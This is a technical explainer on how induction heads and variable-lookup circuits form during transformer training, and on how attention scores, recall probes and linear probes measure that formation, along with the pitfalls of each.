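### Why the jump is sudden

To explain the jump, Reddy wrote the loss as a function of three numbers, one for each stage of the computation. Call them β for the first attention layer, α for the second and ξ for the classifier. With N pairs in the sequence and L possible labels:

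1. The correct label attends to the item before it with weight a₁ = e^β/(e^β + N).
2. The target's QK score with the correct label is then y = α × a₁, and its score with every other token is 0.
3. After the softmax, the target attends to the correct label with weight a₂ = e^y/(e^y + 2N).
4. The correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the sequence by z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), and those of the labels outside it by z′ = ξ × a₂.
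5. The loss is ln(1 + (N−1)e^(−z) + (L−N)e^(−z′)).

All three numbers start at zero, where the slope of the loss with respect to ξ is −(L−N)/(L(2N+1)), or about −0.04 for eight pairs and 32 labels. The slope for α is zero because it is proportional to ξ, and the slope for β is zero because it is proportional to both α and ξ. So only ξ can grow at first. As it does, z′ increases and the classifier rules out the labels that are not in the sequence, which takes the loss from ln 32 (3.47) towards ln 8 (2.08). Once ξ has grown, the slope for α is no longer zero, and once α has grown too, neither is the slope for β. From then on, each increase steepens the slope for the others, and the loss falls sharply, which Reddy describes as a cliff.

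The formula also accounts for the failed runs. When L equals N, the slope for ξ is zero at the start as well, so the network doesn't begin moving towards the solution until chance shifts it off the starting point.

Suppose α in these equations has already grown to 5. While the first layer still attends evenly, a₁ is 0.11 and the target's attention to the correct label is only 0.10, barely above chance (0.06). The target's attention rises to 0.43 when a₁ reaches 0.5, and to 0.88 when a₁ reaches 0.95. A score based on the second layer's attention weights would therefore suggest that both layers learned at the same time, although the second layer's weight matrices had changed earlier. A score computed from those matrices would have detected the growth of α.

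The model leaves out noise and replaces the varying number of competing tokens with a fixed value. It describes this small network well, and correctly predicted that training would be reliable when there were more labels than pairs and unreliable when the numbers were equal. Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms.

### When the pattern is blurred

The finished patterns in these small networks are sharp enough to recognize by eye. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Attention patterns in these models can be much less distinct. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer transformers with RoPE on Reddy's task. The previous-token and induction patterns were faint, and accuracy was lower than with the older method of giving each position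 its own vector.

They then extended the task to two kinds of input, standing in for text and images. Each example consists of an item of the first kind, an item of the second kind and a label. The model trained on the first kind alone before it saw both. Huang and colleagues kept Reddy's measures and changed two of them:

- Previous-token strength comes in two versions, one for attention to the token just before and one for the token two places back. With two items before each label, a model might learn to skip over one of them.
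- Induction-head strength is the average attention from the target to the labels of all examples of the same class, since a class can appear several times in the sequence.

Because the scores average over many sequences, they can detect a consistent preference that is too weak to see in any single pattern. Across models trained on different data, they correlated with accuracy on new items as follows:

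| Measure | One kind of input | Two kinds of input |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token strength, layer 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Induction-head strength, layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Context-label accuracy | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Context-label accuracy lost its correlation because the models had already learned to answer with a label from the sequence. It stayed near its maximum in the second stage of training, so it could not explain differences between runs. The runs still differed in how well the target attended to the right label. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models form the circuit in the first stage and refine it in the second.

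They also argue that the model kept attending one place back and did not learn to skip a token, since the two-back score had a "negligible" correlation with accuracy. But their appendix gives that correlation as 0.48, which is not negligible. Induction-head strength averages the attention weights, so if a class appears four times, a perfect head that divides its attention equally scores only 0.25. This means the score is not comparable between datasets with different amounts of repetition. Adding up the weights would avoid this.

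Removing heads gives stronger evidence for the circuit. In the small model, accuracy fell from 97% to 20% without the best previous-token head and to 6% without the best induction head. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a publicly available model for text and images, removing the top five induction heads reduced accuracy from 74% to 58% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top five previous-token heads reduced it to 65%, but with only 50 test questions, that smaller drop could be noise. During further training on the task, this model's induction-head strength rose along with accuracy while previous-token strength stayed flat, as in the small model.

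### Context length changes the score

A head that spreads its attention evenly over T positions gives each one a weight of 1/T, which is 0.2 for the final A in "A 0 B 1 A". On a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, even attention gives a prefix-matching score of about 0.014, so a score of 0.2 would be more than 14 times the chance level.

Sequence length also affects the score of a head that has learned to attend to the right position. Suppose that position has a QK score 3 higher than every other position. After the softmax, it gets 83% of the attention among five positions but only 17% among 100. To keep 83% among 100, its lead would have to grow to 6.2. Huang and colleagues found that induction-head strength fell as they put more examples in the sequence. Accuracy fell too, so the circuit probably worked less well, but the measured strength would have dropped somewhat even if the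 QK scores had stayed the same.

A fixed cut-off for calling a head an induction head only makes sense for a fixed test. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads on repeated random tokens. But in "A 0 B 1 A", a head that split its attention equally between the two labels would give each 0.5 and pass the 0.3 cut-off without matching anything. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) scales the cut-off to the input, and counts a head only if it gives the relevant labels more than five times the attention they would get by chance.

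Another option is to look for a bend in the score's curve over training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits connected straight lines to the prefix-matching score and takes the first bend as the moment when induction heads emerge. It keeps the test the same length throughout a run, which is the simplest way to keep scores comparable across checkpoints.

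### Attention to a token does not mean the model uses it

Scores computed from attention weights do not measure what a head's OV circuit does. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that had high prefix-matching scores and attended like induction heads, but lowered the logit of the attended token instead of raising it.

They check for this with a copying score. On random tokens, they compute how much the head's output directly raises each token's logit, take the share that goes to the attended token, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. The head helped with translation, and they suspect that later layers process its output further, an effect the copying score would miss because it measures only direct effects on the logits.

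Aoyama and colleagues used a similar measure, the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, and found that it correlated strongly with the prefix-matching score during training. So in ordinary language models, attention is often a fair proxy for a head's effect on the output. It works less well for finer questions, such as which training examples strengthened a given head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces those examples, and its results were worse when it defined induction by the attention pattern alone than when it also included the head's output.

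The identity of the attended token can also mislead. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Other heads in the same model perform a looser form of induction. In a poem, one attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the sound rather than the word. A score that counts only exact repeats underestimates how much induction such heads perform.

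The most direct check is to test what the head can do. Singh and colleagues tested each of the eight second-layer heads in their trained network by switching off the other seven. Heads with higher induction strength solved more of the task, and the strongest reached 98% accuracy alone. Accuracy was also about 98% when only that head was removed, because the other seven compensated. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

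### One specialist among many heads

If one head in a model with 144 heads (12 layers of 12) goes from a score of 0.01 to 0.90 while the rest stay the same, the average over all heads rises by only 0.006. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit*, for example, attention to the correct labels was low when averaged over heads, but some individual heads attended to them considerably.

Researchers therefore usually plot a separate curve for each head. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), where a small transformer learns to match and copy random vectors, all heads had negligible scores at step 120. By step 200, the loss had dropped, and the first layer's heads had become previous-token heads and the second layer's induction heads. Averaging within each layer would have been harmless there, because all the heads in a layer took on the same role. In Singh and colleagues' network, by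 contrast, one head became an induction head before the others and remained the strongest.

Plotting a separate curve for each head is impractical with thousands of heads, and Aoyama and colleagues report only the highest score at each checkpoint. This maximum reveals a specialized head even if it is the only one. However, the best of many untrained heads will score above chance by luck, and the highest score can come from different heads at different checkpoints. A smooth curve may then hide one head's score falling while another's rises, so it helps to record which head produced each point.

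## What can a probe show about a half-trained network?

A head's attention weights depend on everything that feeds into it, so the attention pattern can still look blurred when a weight matrix has already learned its function. This happens in the second layer in Reddy's equations. Researchers use probes to detect this kind of learning.

A probe can be either a memory recall probe, which tests a weight matrix directly, or a linear probe, which researchers train on a network's activations.

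### A weight matrix as a store of pairs

Let u be the vector for an input and v the vector for the output it should lead to, both of length one. Their outer product, v uᵀ, is a matrix that turns u into v and turns any vector at right angles to u into zero. Several pairs can therefore share one matrix:

W = Σ α_ij × v_j u_iᵀ,

where α_ij is the strength of the link from input i to output j. To read a strength back, we multiply W by u_i and take the dot product with v_j. The result, v_jᵀ W u_i, is close to α_ij as long as the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Random vectors with many dimensions are: with 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.09. A matrix that works like this is an associative memory.

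Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that gradient descent builds such matrices. When the embeddings are fixed and the matrix has to predict the next token from the current token z, each training step updates the matrix for every possible next token k. It adds the outer product of k's output vector and z's embedding, scaled in proportion to the true probability of k after z minus the probability the model gave it. This strengthens the link from z to k if the model underestimated that probability and weakens it if the model overestimated it.

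To score a matrix, researchers write down the list M of pairs (i, j) that it ought to store. The recall score is

R = (1/|M|) × Σ 1[the output with the highest score v_j′ᵀ W u_i is j],

where the sum runs over all pairs in M, and j′ runs over all candidate outputs.

Take a matrix that should link u₁ to v₁, u₂ to v₂ and u₃ to v₃. The first pair is common in the training data, so its link has a strength of 3, while the other two have a strength of 1. The output vectors are at right angles to one another, but u₁ and u₃ overlap, with a dot product of 0.4. The scores are then:

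| Input | Score of v₁ | Score of v₂ | Score of v₃ | Highest | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | v₁ | yes |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | v₂ | yes |
| u₃ | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | v₁ | no |

The 1.2 in the last row is the first link's strength times the overlap (3 × 0.4). Recall is 2/3, even though the matrix contains all three pairs. If further training raises the third link's strength to 2, v₃ has the highest score in the last row, 2 against 1.2, and recall becomes 1. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), which trains networks to recall facts, cites earlier work showing that token frequencies and correlated embeddings both affect this kind of interference.

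Recall depends only on which candidate scores highest, so it misses gradual growth. The third link could strengthen from 0 to 1.19 without changing recall. Recall also ignores how far the top score exceeds the others, which matters in attention layers. If position 256 has a QK score with position 255 that is 1 higher than with any other position, recall counts that pair as stored, but position 255 gets only about 1% of the attention after the softmax.

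### Which matrix learns first

Bietti and colleagues used recall to follow an induction circuit as it formed. They generated sequences of 256 characters in which each character depends on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which is sampled anew for every sequence. For example, if q is a trigger and its output is m, every q in that sequence is followed by m. The m after the first q is unpredictable, but an induction circuit can predict the later ones. An ordinary two-layer transformer did so with 95% accuracy (over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence), compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

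To know which pairs each matrix should store, they simplified the network. It has one head per layer, and all the embeddings keep their random starting values throughout training. So does the first layer's OV circuit, which gives each character a new vector, nearly at right angles to the old one. This vector serves as a tag: when a head copies q's tag to the next position, that position carries the information that q came before it. The second layer's value matrix is also frozen, and the query matrices are fixed so that they change nothing. That leaves four matrices to train:

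| Matrix | Pairs it should store | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | each position and the one before it | a previous-token head |
| Second-layer attention | each character and its own tag | attention to positions that follow an earlier copy |
| Second-layer output | each attended character and its output vector | a higher logit for that character |
| Feed-forward layer | each character and those that usually follow it | predictions from Shakespeare's statistics |

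The network was first trained only on the predictable outputs, without the feed-forward layer and with some of the matrices frozen until step 300. The attention matrices learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first. The output matrix could learn its pairs alone, while attention was still spread almost evenly, but the model's accuracy remained poor. The second layer's attention matrix learned more easily with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's did with the second's frozen. Training both together seemed to help, so the order is only a tendency.

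A theoretical analysis of the gradients explains this order:

1. With even attention, the second layer's output is a mixture of all the characters in the sequence. The correct answer is always in the mixture, because it followed the trigger earlier, while any other character may be missing. Over many sequences, the output matrix learns to raise the logits of the characters in the mixture.
2. Once it does, attending more to the correct answer's position raises that answer's logit. The first layer still attends evenly, so each position has faint tags of every character up to that point. The answer's position has the trigger's tag, but positions before the first trigger do not. The second layer's attention matrix therefore learns to match a character with its own tag.
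3. The second layer now attends to every position from the first trigger onwards. To single out the position right after the trigger, the first layer has to attend to the previous character, and its gradient pushes it that way.

The proof takes one large step for each matrix, in this order, with unlimited data. It shows that this order works. The evidence that other orders work less well comes from the freezing test.

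The recall scores also helped explain why some training runs were slow. The circuit took longer to form when the triggers were few, were rare characters, or changed from sequence to sequence. Bietti and colleagues suspect from the scores that the output matrix was the bottleneck in the first two cases and the attention matrices in the third.

### When the list of pairs is wrong

The usefulness of a recall score depends on the list of pairs it tests. When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together, the feed-forward layer learned the Shakespeare statistics first. The output matrix's recall also rose quickly, but predictions of the trigger outputs improved only a little until the attention matrices caught up. Later in training, the scores for the output matrix and the feed-forward layer got slightly worse.

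Their explanation is that the feed-forward layer receives both the induction head's output and the current character, and may learn to use both, for instance to decide if a character is acting as a trigger in this sequence. The two matrices would then perform the task together in a way the original list does not describe. This is a conjecture, but it means a falling recall score need not indicate that a circuit is breaking down.

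The list can also include pairs that the task rarely needs. The first layer stored the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones, probably because a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trained a similar network on sequences of 256 tokens and found that its first layer did not store most of the pairs beyond position 128. A second network, which encodes the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, stored over 90% of its pairs. The two scores refer to different lists, because the second network has to link each token with "one place back" and has no separate pair for each position. The missing pairs make the first network fail on sequences where a trigger first appears late, though Wang and Sato call such sequences contrived.

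Choosing which matrix to score is harder in larger models. Bietti and colleagues found similar recall curves when they also trained the embeddings and added a nonlinear MLP and normalization. But with four heads per layer, one first-layer head performed most of the previous-token attention, and several second-layer heads shared the induction task.

### Training a linear probe at every checkpoint

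A linear probe does not need a list of intended pairs, only inputs with known labels, such as which variable a number belongs to. Researchers run one checkpoint on many inputs and record the vector h at a chosen position and layer. They then fit a classifier,

probabilities = softmax(W h + b),

to predict the label from h, without changing the network itself. The probe's test accuracy is the share of new inputs for which it gives the right label. If it is well above what guessing would achieve, a weighted sum of the numbers in h is enough to recover much of the information.

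Researchers usually train a new probe for each layer and checkpoint, because training can move the same information to a different direction in the vector. Reusing an old probe tests whether the information has kept its format. *Represented but misread* (2026) runs this test on language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes fitted on the earlier version to identify a text's authorship still worked on the later one at the positions of the text, but worked less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer. However, on one set of texts, 89% of the probe scores at the text positions were already at their maximum, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a change there.

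### Eight symbols and a hidden tree

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) used linear probes on a task where theory predicts what information each improvement requires. An artificial grammar starts with one symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others in each of three rounds, producing a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols, and each symbol can become any of 2 pairs or 16 triples. The transformer has to predict the last token from all the earlier tokens, and it never sees the intermediate symbols.

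The groups are hard to identify because they have no visible boundaries. The last three tokens may come from one symbol, or the last two may be a pair that follows an unrelated token. The inside–outside algorithm is a standard method for such problems. Its inside pass works up from the tokens to find which symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to narrow the options.

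Parley trained transformers with 6 and 12 layers and tested them on sentences in which every symbol had expanded into three, giving 27 tokens per sentence. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences has this form. The loss fell in steps, and Parley fitted probes at one checkpoint from each stage, using 32,768 sentences per probe. Each probe had to recover a hidden symbol from the position of the last token that the symbol produced. The losses below follow from Parley's formulas, and random guessing would give a loss of 2.08.

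| Stage | Training step | Predicted loss | Newly readable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | 1.21 | — |
| 1b | 16,384 | 0.69 | the one behind tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 0.35 | the one behind tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 0.26 | the one behind tokens 1–9 |

In stage 1a, the model uses only the last few tokens and cannot tell a triple from a pair. If tokens 22–24 form a group, the last three tokens almost certainly do too, because two valid triples rarely occur in a row by accident. Recognizing that group therefore lets the model tell a triple from a pair and lowers the loss to 0.69. Once the model also has the symbol behind tokens 19–21, it can use the next level of the grammar, which limits which symbol can follow the symbols for tokens 19–21 and 22–24, and so which token can come last. The symbol behind tokens 1–9 lets it use the top level too.

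The probes for these symbols reached their full accuracy by the middle layer. Parley then fitted probes for the last token itself, which is equivalent to replacing the later layers with a newly trained output layer. Early in training, these probes stopped improving after the first few layers, but in the finished models they kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley concludes that the first half carries out the inside pass and the second half the outside pass. When all the training sentences had the same tree, a three-layer model had a simpler structure, and a probe after layer k could reach the best possible loss for stage k.

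Parley did not report tests with an untrained network, shuffled labels or interventions on the activations. The earlier checkpoints partly make up for this. The probes had the same size, labels and amount of data at every stage, so a probe that could work out the symbols on its own should have succeeded from the start. The loss is also evidence, because no model can reach the later plateaus from the last few tokens alone. The results do not show whether the model reads the symbols from the same directions as the probes. With one checkpoint per stage, they also cannot show whether a symbol became readable before the loss fell or at the same time.

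### Readable before the model can answer

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, and saved up to 256 checkpoints per run. He counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before that, linear probes on the final layer could already predict much of the answer. The smallest model, for instance, never copied five digits correctly, but a probe predicted 81% of the individual digits.

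The model's output layer is also a linear readout of the final layer, so such a gap would mean that the final layer contains the information in a form the output layer can't yet use. But the two percentages measure different things, as Billa notes. The model has to get the whole answer right, while the probe gets credit for each character. If the probe's errors were independent, 81% per digit would give 35% for all five, which is still well above zero. For adding two-digit numbers, the same model scored 43% and the probe 75%. The same calculation with 75% per digit gives 56% for a two-digit sum and 42% for a three-digit one, so most of that gap could come from the scoring.

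The comparison task is a more extreme case. The model has to write LESS, EQUAL or GREATER one letter at a time, and only the first letter depends on the two numbers. If LESS and GREATER are equally common, guessing the first letter and getting the rest right gets 91% of the letters right overall. The probes scored only slightly better, between 94% and 97%. Billa found that probes on this task already scored highly when the network's weights were random.

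### How much of the work does the probe do?

An untrained network is an important control because its random layers still pass on much of the input, which a probe can learn to use. Only the improvement over the probe's score on the untrained network is evidence that the network has learned.

A probe's score can even fall below its starting value. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, trained a transformer to label images by one of six properties, such as colour or shape, inferring the relevant property from examples. They probed the network for all six. In the harder versions of the task, the score stayed below that of the untrained network throughout training. It was still about 0.8 after 50 epochs, which would look like success without that comparison. Adding a loss term that rewarded the network for keeping the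 six properties recoverable made the learning plateau much shorter.

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorize. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the fraction of a task that remains, compares probes of increasing size on true and shuffled labels. If a larger probe does better on both, the gain may come from the probe. If it improves more on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the activations contain the information. No probe can predict random labels for entirely new inputs, so this control works only if something in the training data recurs in the test data, for example if each token always keeps the same random label.

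Another option is to limit what the probe can do. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to tell tasks apart in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. Probes that used all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector succeeded at every layer, so they didn't show where the relevant processing happens. Probes restricted to a single direction narrowed the location to layers 0 to 15. Intervening on the activations had the largest effect at layer 5.

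A probe that is too simple can miss information in the activations. If an activation stores two bits as two separate numbers, those numbers determine whether the bits differ. But a linear probe, which relies on a weighted sum of the numbers, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent, and describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

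In their model's addition module, Exoo and colleagues found that linear probes could not predict the model's answer from the vector entering the final MLP, but could from the vector leaving it. The first vector already contained enough information about both numbers to determine their sum, and the MLP converted this information into a form that a linear readout could use. The change in probe accuracy therefore shows where the model does the addition.

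### Present but not used

A successful probe shows that someone could recover the information from the activations, but the rest of the network may ignore it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change it and observe the output. If w is the direction that a probe reads, they can replace the activation h with

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) × w,

which sets the probe's reading along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If the model's answers change more than they do after the removal of a random direction, the model probably uses something along w.

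Information that a probe can read often has little effect on the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its broader category. In two Llama models, these directions predicted the category and influenced the models' choice of words. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the category reasonably well but influenced the output only weakly.

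Even when a model uses the information, the probe's weights may point to the wrong part of the activation. A probe learns whatever separates the labels, including features that occur alongside the one the model relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

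*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the model's count, although linear probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read it easily from the same positions, but changing those activations no longer had any effect, apparently because attention had stopped carrying information from there to the position that produces the answer.

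Researchers have to repeat the intervention at each training checkpoint, because a direction that has no effect on the output at step 1,000 may affect it by step 5,000, once a later layer has learned to use it. The probe's accuracy can stay the same throughout.

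## In what order does a transformer learn to look up variables and add them?

Exoo and colleagues used all three kinds of measure on their variable-lookup model. In a problem such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", the model has to find the value of b and add 19 to it, modulo 59. An induction circuit can do the lookup, and the rotation method can do the addition. These mechanisms are very different, so scoring them separately can show which one the model learns first and when it starts to use them together.

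### The task and the held-out cases

The task uses the numbers from 0 to 58 and 12 variables. A sum can contain no variables (17 + 32), one (b + 19) or two (b + f). Every problem is 16 tokens long, for example:

· · · · c 1 · f 17 a 42 · + f 19 =

This sequence sets c = 1, f = 17 and a = 42, and the model must compute f + 19, which is 36. The dots are filler tokens, which Exoo and colleagues scattered at random so that the model could not rely on the absolute positions of the assignments. Tokens can only attend backwards, so the plus sign comes before the two terms of the sum to signal its start. The two positions after the plus sign are the operand slots.

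The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its vectors have 128 dimensions. Only the second layer has an MLP, with 512 neurons, because an MLP in the first layer was unnecessary. The researchers also left out biases and normalization to make the circuit easier to find. They generated new sequences throughout training instead of reusing a fixed dataset.

The training data left out two kinds of cases. First, about 30% of the 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers never appeared in any form. If the pair (1, 3) was held out, training did not include 1 + 3, c + 3 with c = 1, or 1 + c with c = 3. Second, some variables never appeared in one of the operand slots. For example, training might include 14 + b but not b + 14.

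By the end of training, the model solved over 98% of test problems with zero, one or two variables. It reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out number pairs and 99.6% on held-out variable positions, so it had learned rules that extend beyond its training examples.

In separate runs of 30,000 steps, models learned to add unseen pairs of numbers only when their training data included at least a quarter of all possible pairs. To solve all two-variable problems, they needed about one two-variable problem in training for every five without variables.

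### How the finished circuit solves f + 19

In the finished model, the example above goes through four steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 17 attends to f. The head's OV circuit adds a tag for f to the vector at 17's position, as in the network of Bietti and colleagues.
2. In the same layer, the "=" token attends to the two operand slots. It receives f's tag from one and a similar vector for 19 from the other.
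3. In the second layer, f's tag is part of the query at "=". It matches the key at 17's position, which contains the same tag, so "=" attends to 17. It also attends directly to 19, which needs no lookup.
4. The second layer's OV circuit copies both numbers to the "=" position, and the MLP converts them into the answer, 36.

When a sum has no variables, the "=" token attends to the two numbers in the operand slots. The MLP does the same work whether or not the sum has variables. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors entering the MLP on different sequences. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction when the sequences called for the same addition, such as 3 + 4 written with variables and with plain numbers, and were much less alike when the additions differed.

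On ideal inputs, the MLP got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%), although about 1,000 of the pairs had never appeared in training. Its neurons follow the wave pattern that Gromov derived for modular addition in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023).

The first layer's previous-token pattern comes from two preferences that together select the nearest variable to the left. The QK score from a number to a variable is high whatever the variable's position, and the position part of the score generally increases towards the right. The position two places before an assigned number can't contain a variable, because the number's own variable comes in between and the token before that is either filler or another number. The head can therefore give that position a high positional score without selecting the wrong variable. Once we exclude positions where no variable can occur, the immediately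 preceding position has the highest positional score every time. A recall test that included the impossible positions could give this head a low score even though it always finds the right variable.

### Seven measures for three jobs

Exoo and colleagues tracked seven quantities during training:

| Name in the paper | What it tests | Family |
|---|---|---|
| `ov2_mlp2_accuracy` | whether the MLP adds each of the 3,481 pairs correctly when it receives the right number vectors | restricted accuracy |
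| `attn_l1_num_to_prev` | whether assigned numbers attend to the variable before them | attention-pattern score |
| `attn_l1_equal_to_operands` | whether "=" attends to the two operand slots | attention-pattern score |
| `attn_l2_equal_to_values` | whether "=" attends to the two numbers it has to add | attention-pattern score |
| `qk1_num_to_prev_var` | whether the first layer's weights link each position to the one before it | memory recall probe |
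| `qk2_ov1_var_identity` | whether the second layer's weights match each variable's tag with itself | memory recall probe |
| `probe_l1_var_from_num` | whether a linear classifier can name the variable from the vector at its number, after the first attention layer | linear probe |

One of the seven measures tests addition. Three test whether numbers get the right tags. Of these, the recall probe tests the weights that should produce the attention pattern, the attention score measures the pattern on real sequences, and the linear probe tests the result. The other three measures test routing, meaning whether the "=" token receives the variable's name and uses it to find the number.

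The paper numbers the layers from 0 in some places and from 1 in others, so some measures appear under two names. It also refers to layer 1 when describing `attn_l2_equal_to_values`, although the `l2` in the name means layer 2. The analysis of the finished circuit places this attention in the second of the two layers.

### Addition comes first

In about the first 5,000 steps, the addition module's restricted accuracy rose sharply. By the end of this phase, the model solved every problem that had no variables but could not yet reliably solve those that did.

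Part of the lookup mechanism was probably already forming towards the end of the phase, when the linear probe could identify a number's variable 80% of the time. The baseline for this score should be higher than the 8% expected from random guessing among 12 variables, because even a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens leaves a trace of each earlier variable at a number's position. A probe could then guess among the variables seen so far, and for the first number there is only one. Such guessing would be right 52% of the time with four assignments (the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) and 61% of the time with three. The probe's score is above both figures, so the first layer had probably begun to favour the right variable.

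### Lookup appears within 100 steps

Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy jumped on all the test sets except those with held-out variable positions. Exoo and colleagues compared the model's attention before and after the jump.

Before then, the "=" token's first-layer attention went only to operands that were already numbers. On f + 19, "=" attended to 19 but not to f, so it did not receive f's tag. The second layer's weights also matched each variable's tag with itself only weakly. The model could not reliably find 17, no matter how well its position was tagged.

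After the jump, the "=" token attended to both operand slots, and each tag clearly matched itself better than any other. The linear probe also reached 100% in this phase. Collecting the tag and matching it are of little use without each other, which would help explain why accuracy rose so quickly, but the researchers did not test this by changing one part alone. Both changes happened within the same 100 steps, so comparing the models before and after doesn't show which came first.

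The circuit was now complete for most problems, but the three routing scores levelled off between 80% and 99% for thousands of steps. The model still performed worse on the test sets with held-out variable positions.

### The variable that the average hid

Exoo and colleagues traced the remaining errors to a single variable, b. At step 14,500, the model still failed completely on two-variable sums with b in the second slot. In the last phase, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it learned these sums, and its accuracy on held-out variable positions caught up with the rest. By the end, accuracy was above 99% on all the test sets.

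An average over variables conceals this kind of failure. Suppose a lookup score counts all 12 variables equally. If the model always succeeds on 11 of them and always fails on b, the score is 11/12, or 92%. The score would be the same if the model succeeded 92% of the time on every variable:

| | Every variable at 92% | b at 0%, the others at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 12 variables | 92% | 92% |
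| Lookups of b | 92% | 0% |
| Sums of two other variables, if both lookups must succeed | 84% | 100% |

These situations call for different explanations. In the middle column, the routing mechanism is somewhat unreliable for all variables, and further training might gradually strengthen it. In the right-hand column, the mechanism works for every variable but one. Testing more problems would make the average more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Plotting a separate curve for each variable would, just as plotting one for each attention head shows when a single head has specialized.

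Averaging over more cases makes the failure even harder to see. If b fails only in the second slot and a score covers all 12 variables in both slots, only one of 24 combinations fails, and the score is 96%. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "hidden stratification" and gives the example of a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer.

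Exoo and colleagues attribute the plateau in the routing scores to the variable b. That may explain the scores near the top of the range, but probably not a score close to 80%. If the variables are equally common and each lookup counts once, failing on one variable lowers the score by at most 8 percentage points. An attention score can also fall short of 100% because the head gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, even when it attends mostly to the right one. Exoo and colleagues do not report how much each cause contributed.

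### How weak attention becomes complete failure

The problem with b started in the first layer. The "=" token attended to b less than to other variables, so it received a weaker copy of b's tag. In the second layer, the "=" token then failed to attend to b's number. As the first-layer attention to b improved, the second-layer scores and the accuracy improved too.

The two layers are connected because attention weights scale whatever a head copies. Leaving out other contributions, the second-layer QK score for b's number is

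score = (attention from "=" to b) × (attention from b's number to b) × (match of b's tag with itself).

A modest imbalance in first-layer attention can become a large one in the second layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the sum f + b the "=" token gives 60% of its first-layer attention to f and 40% to b. Suppose also that each assigned number attends fully to its own variable, and that each tag matches itself with a strength of 10. The second-layer scores are then 6 for f's number and 4 for b's. If we ignore all other positions, the softmax gives 88% of the attention to f's number and 12% to b's.

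The effect on the answer depends on how the MLP treats unequal inputs. In the idealised MLP that Exoo and colleagues use in their theory, attention p to a number m and attention q to a number n produce these logits:

| Possible answer | Logit | Equal attention | 88% and 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + n | 2pq | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| m + m | p² | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| n + n | q² | 0.25 | 0.01 |

When both numbers get equal attention, the correct sum has the highest logit. When f's number gets 88% of the attention and the other gets 12%, the model doubles f's number instead. The correct sum has the highest logit only if neither number gets more than twice as much attention as the other. The trained MLP may not have exactly this limit, but the example shows how a variable that gets somewhat weak attention can fail every time even though the addition module works perfectly.

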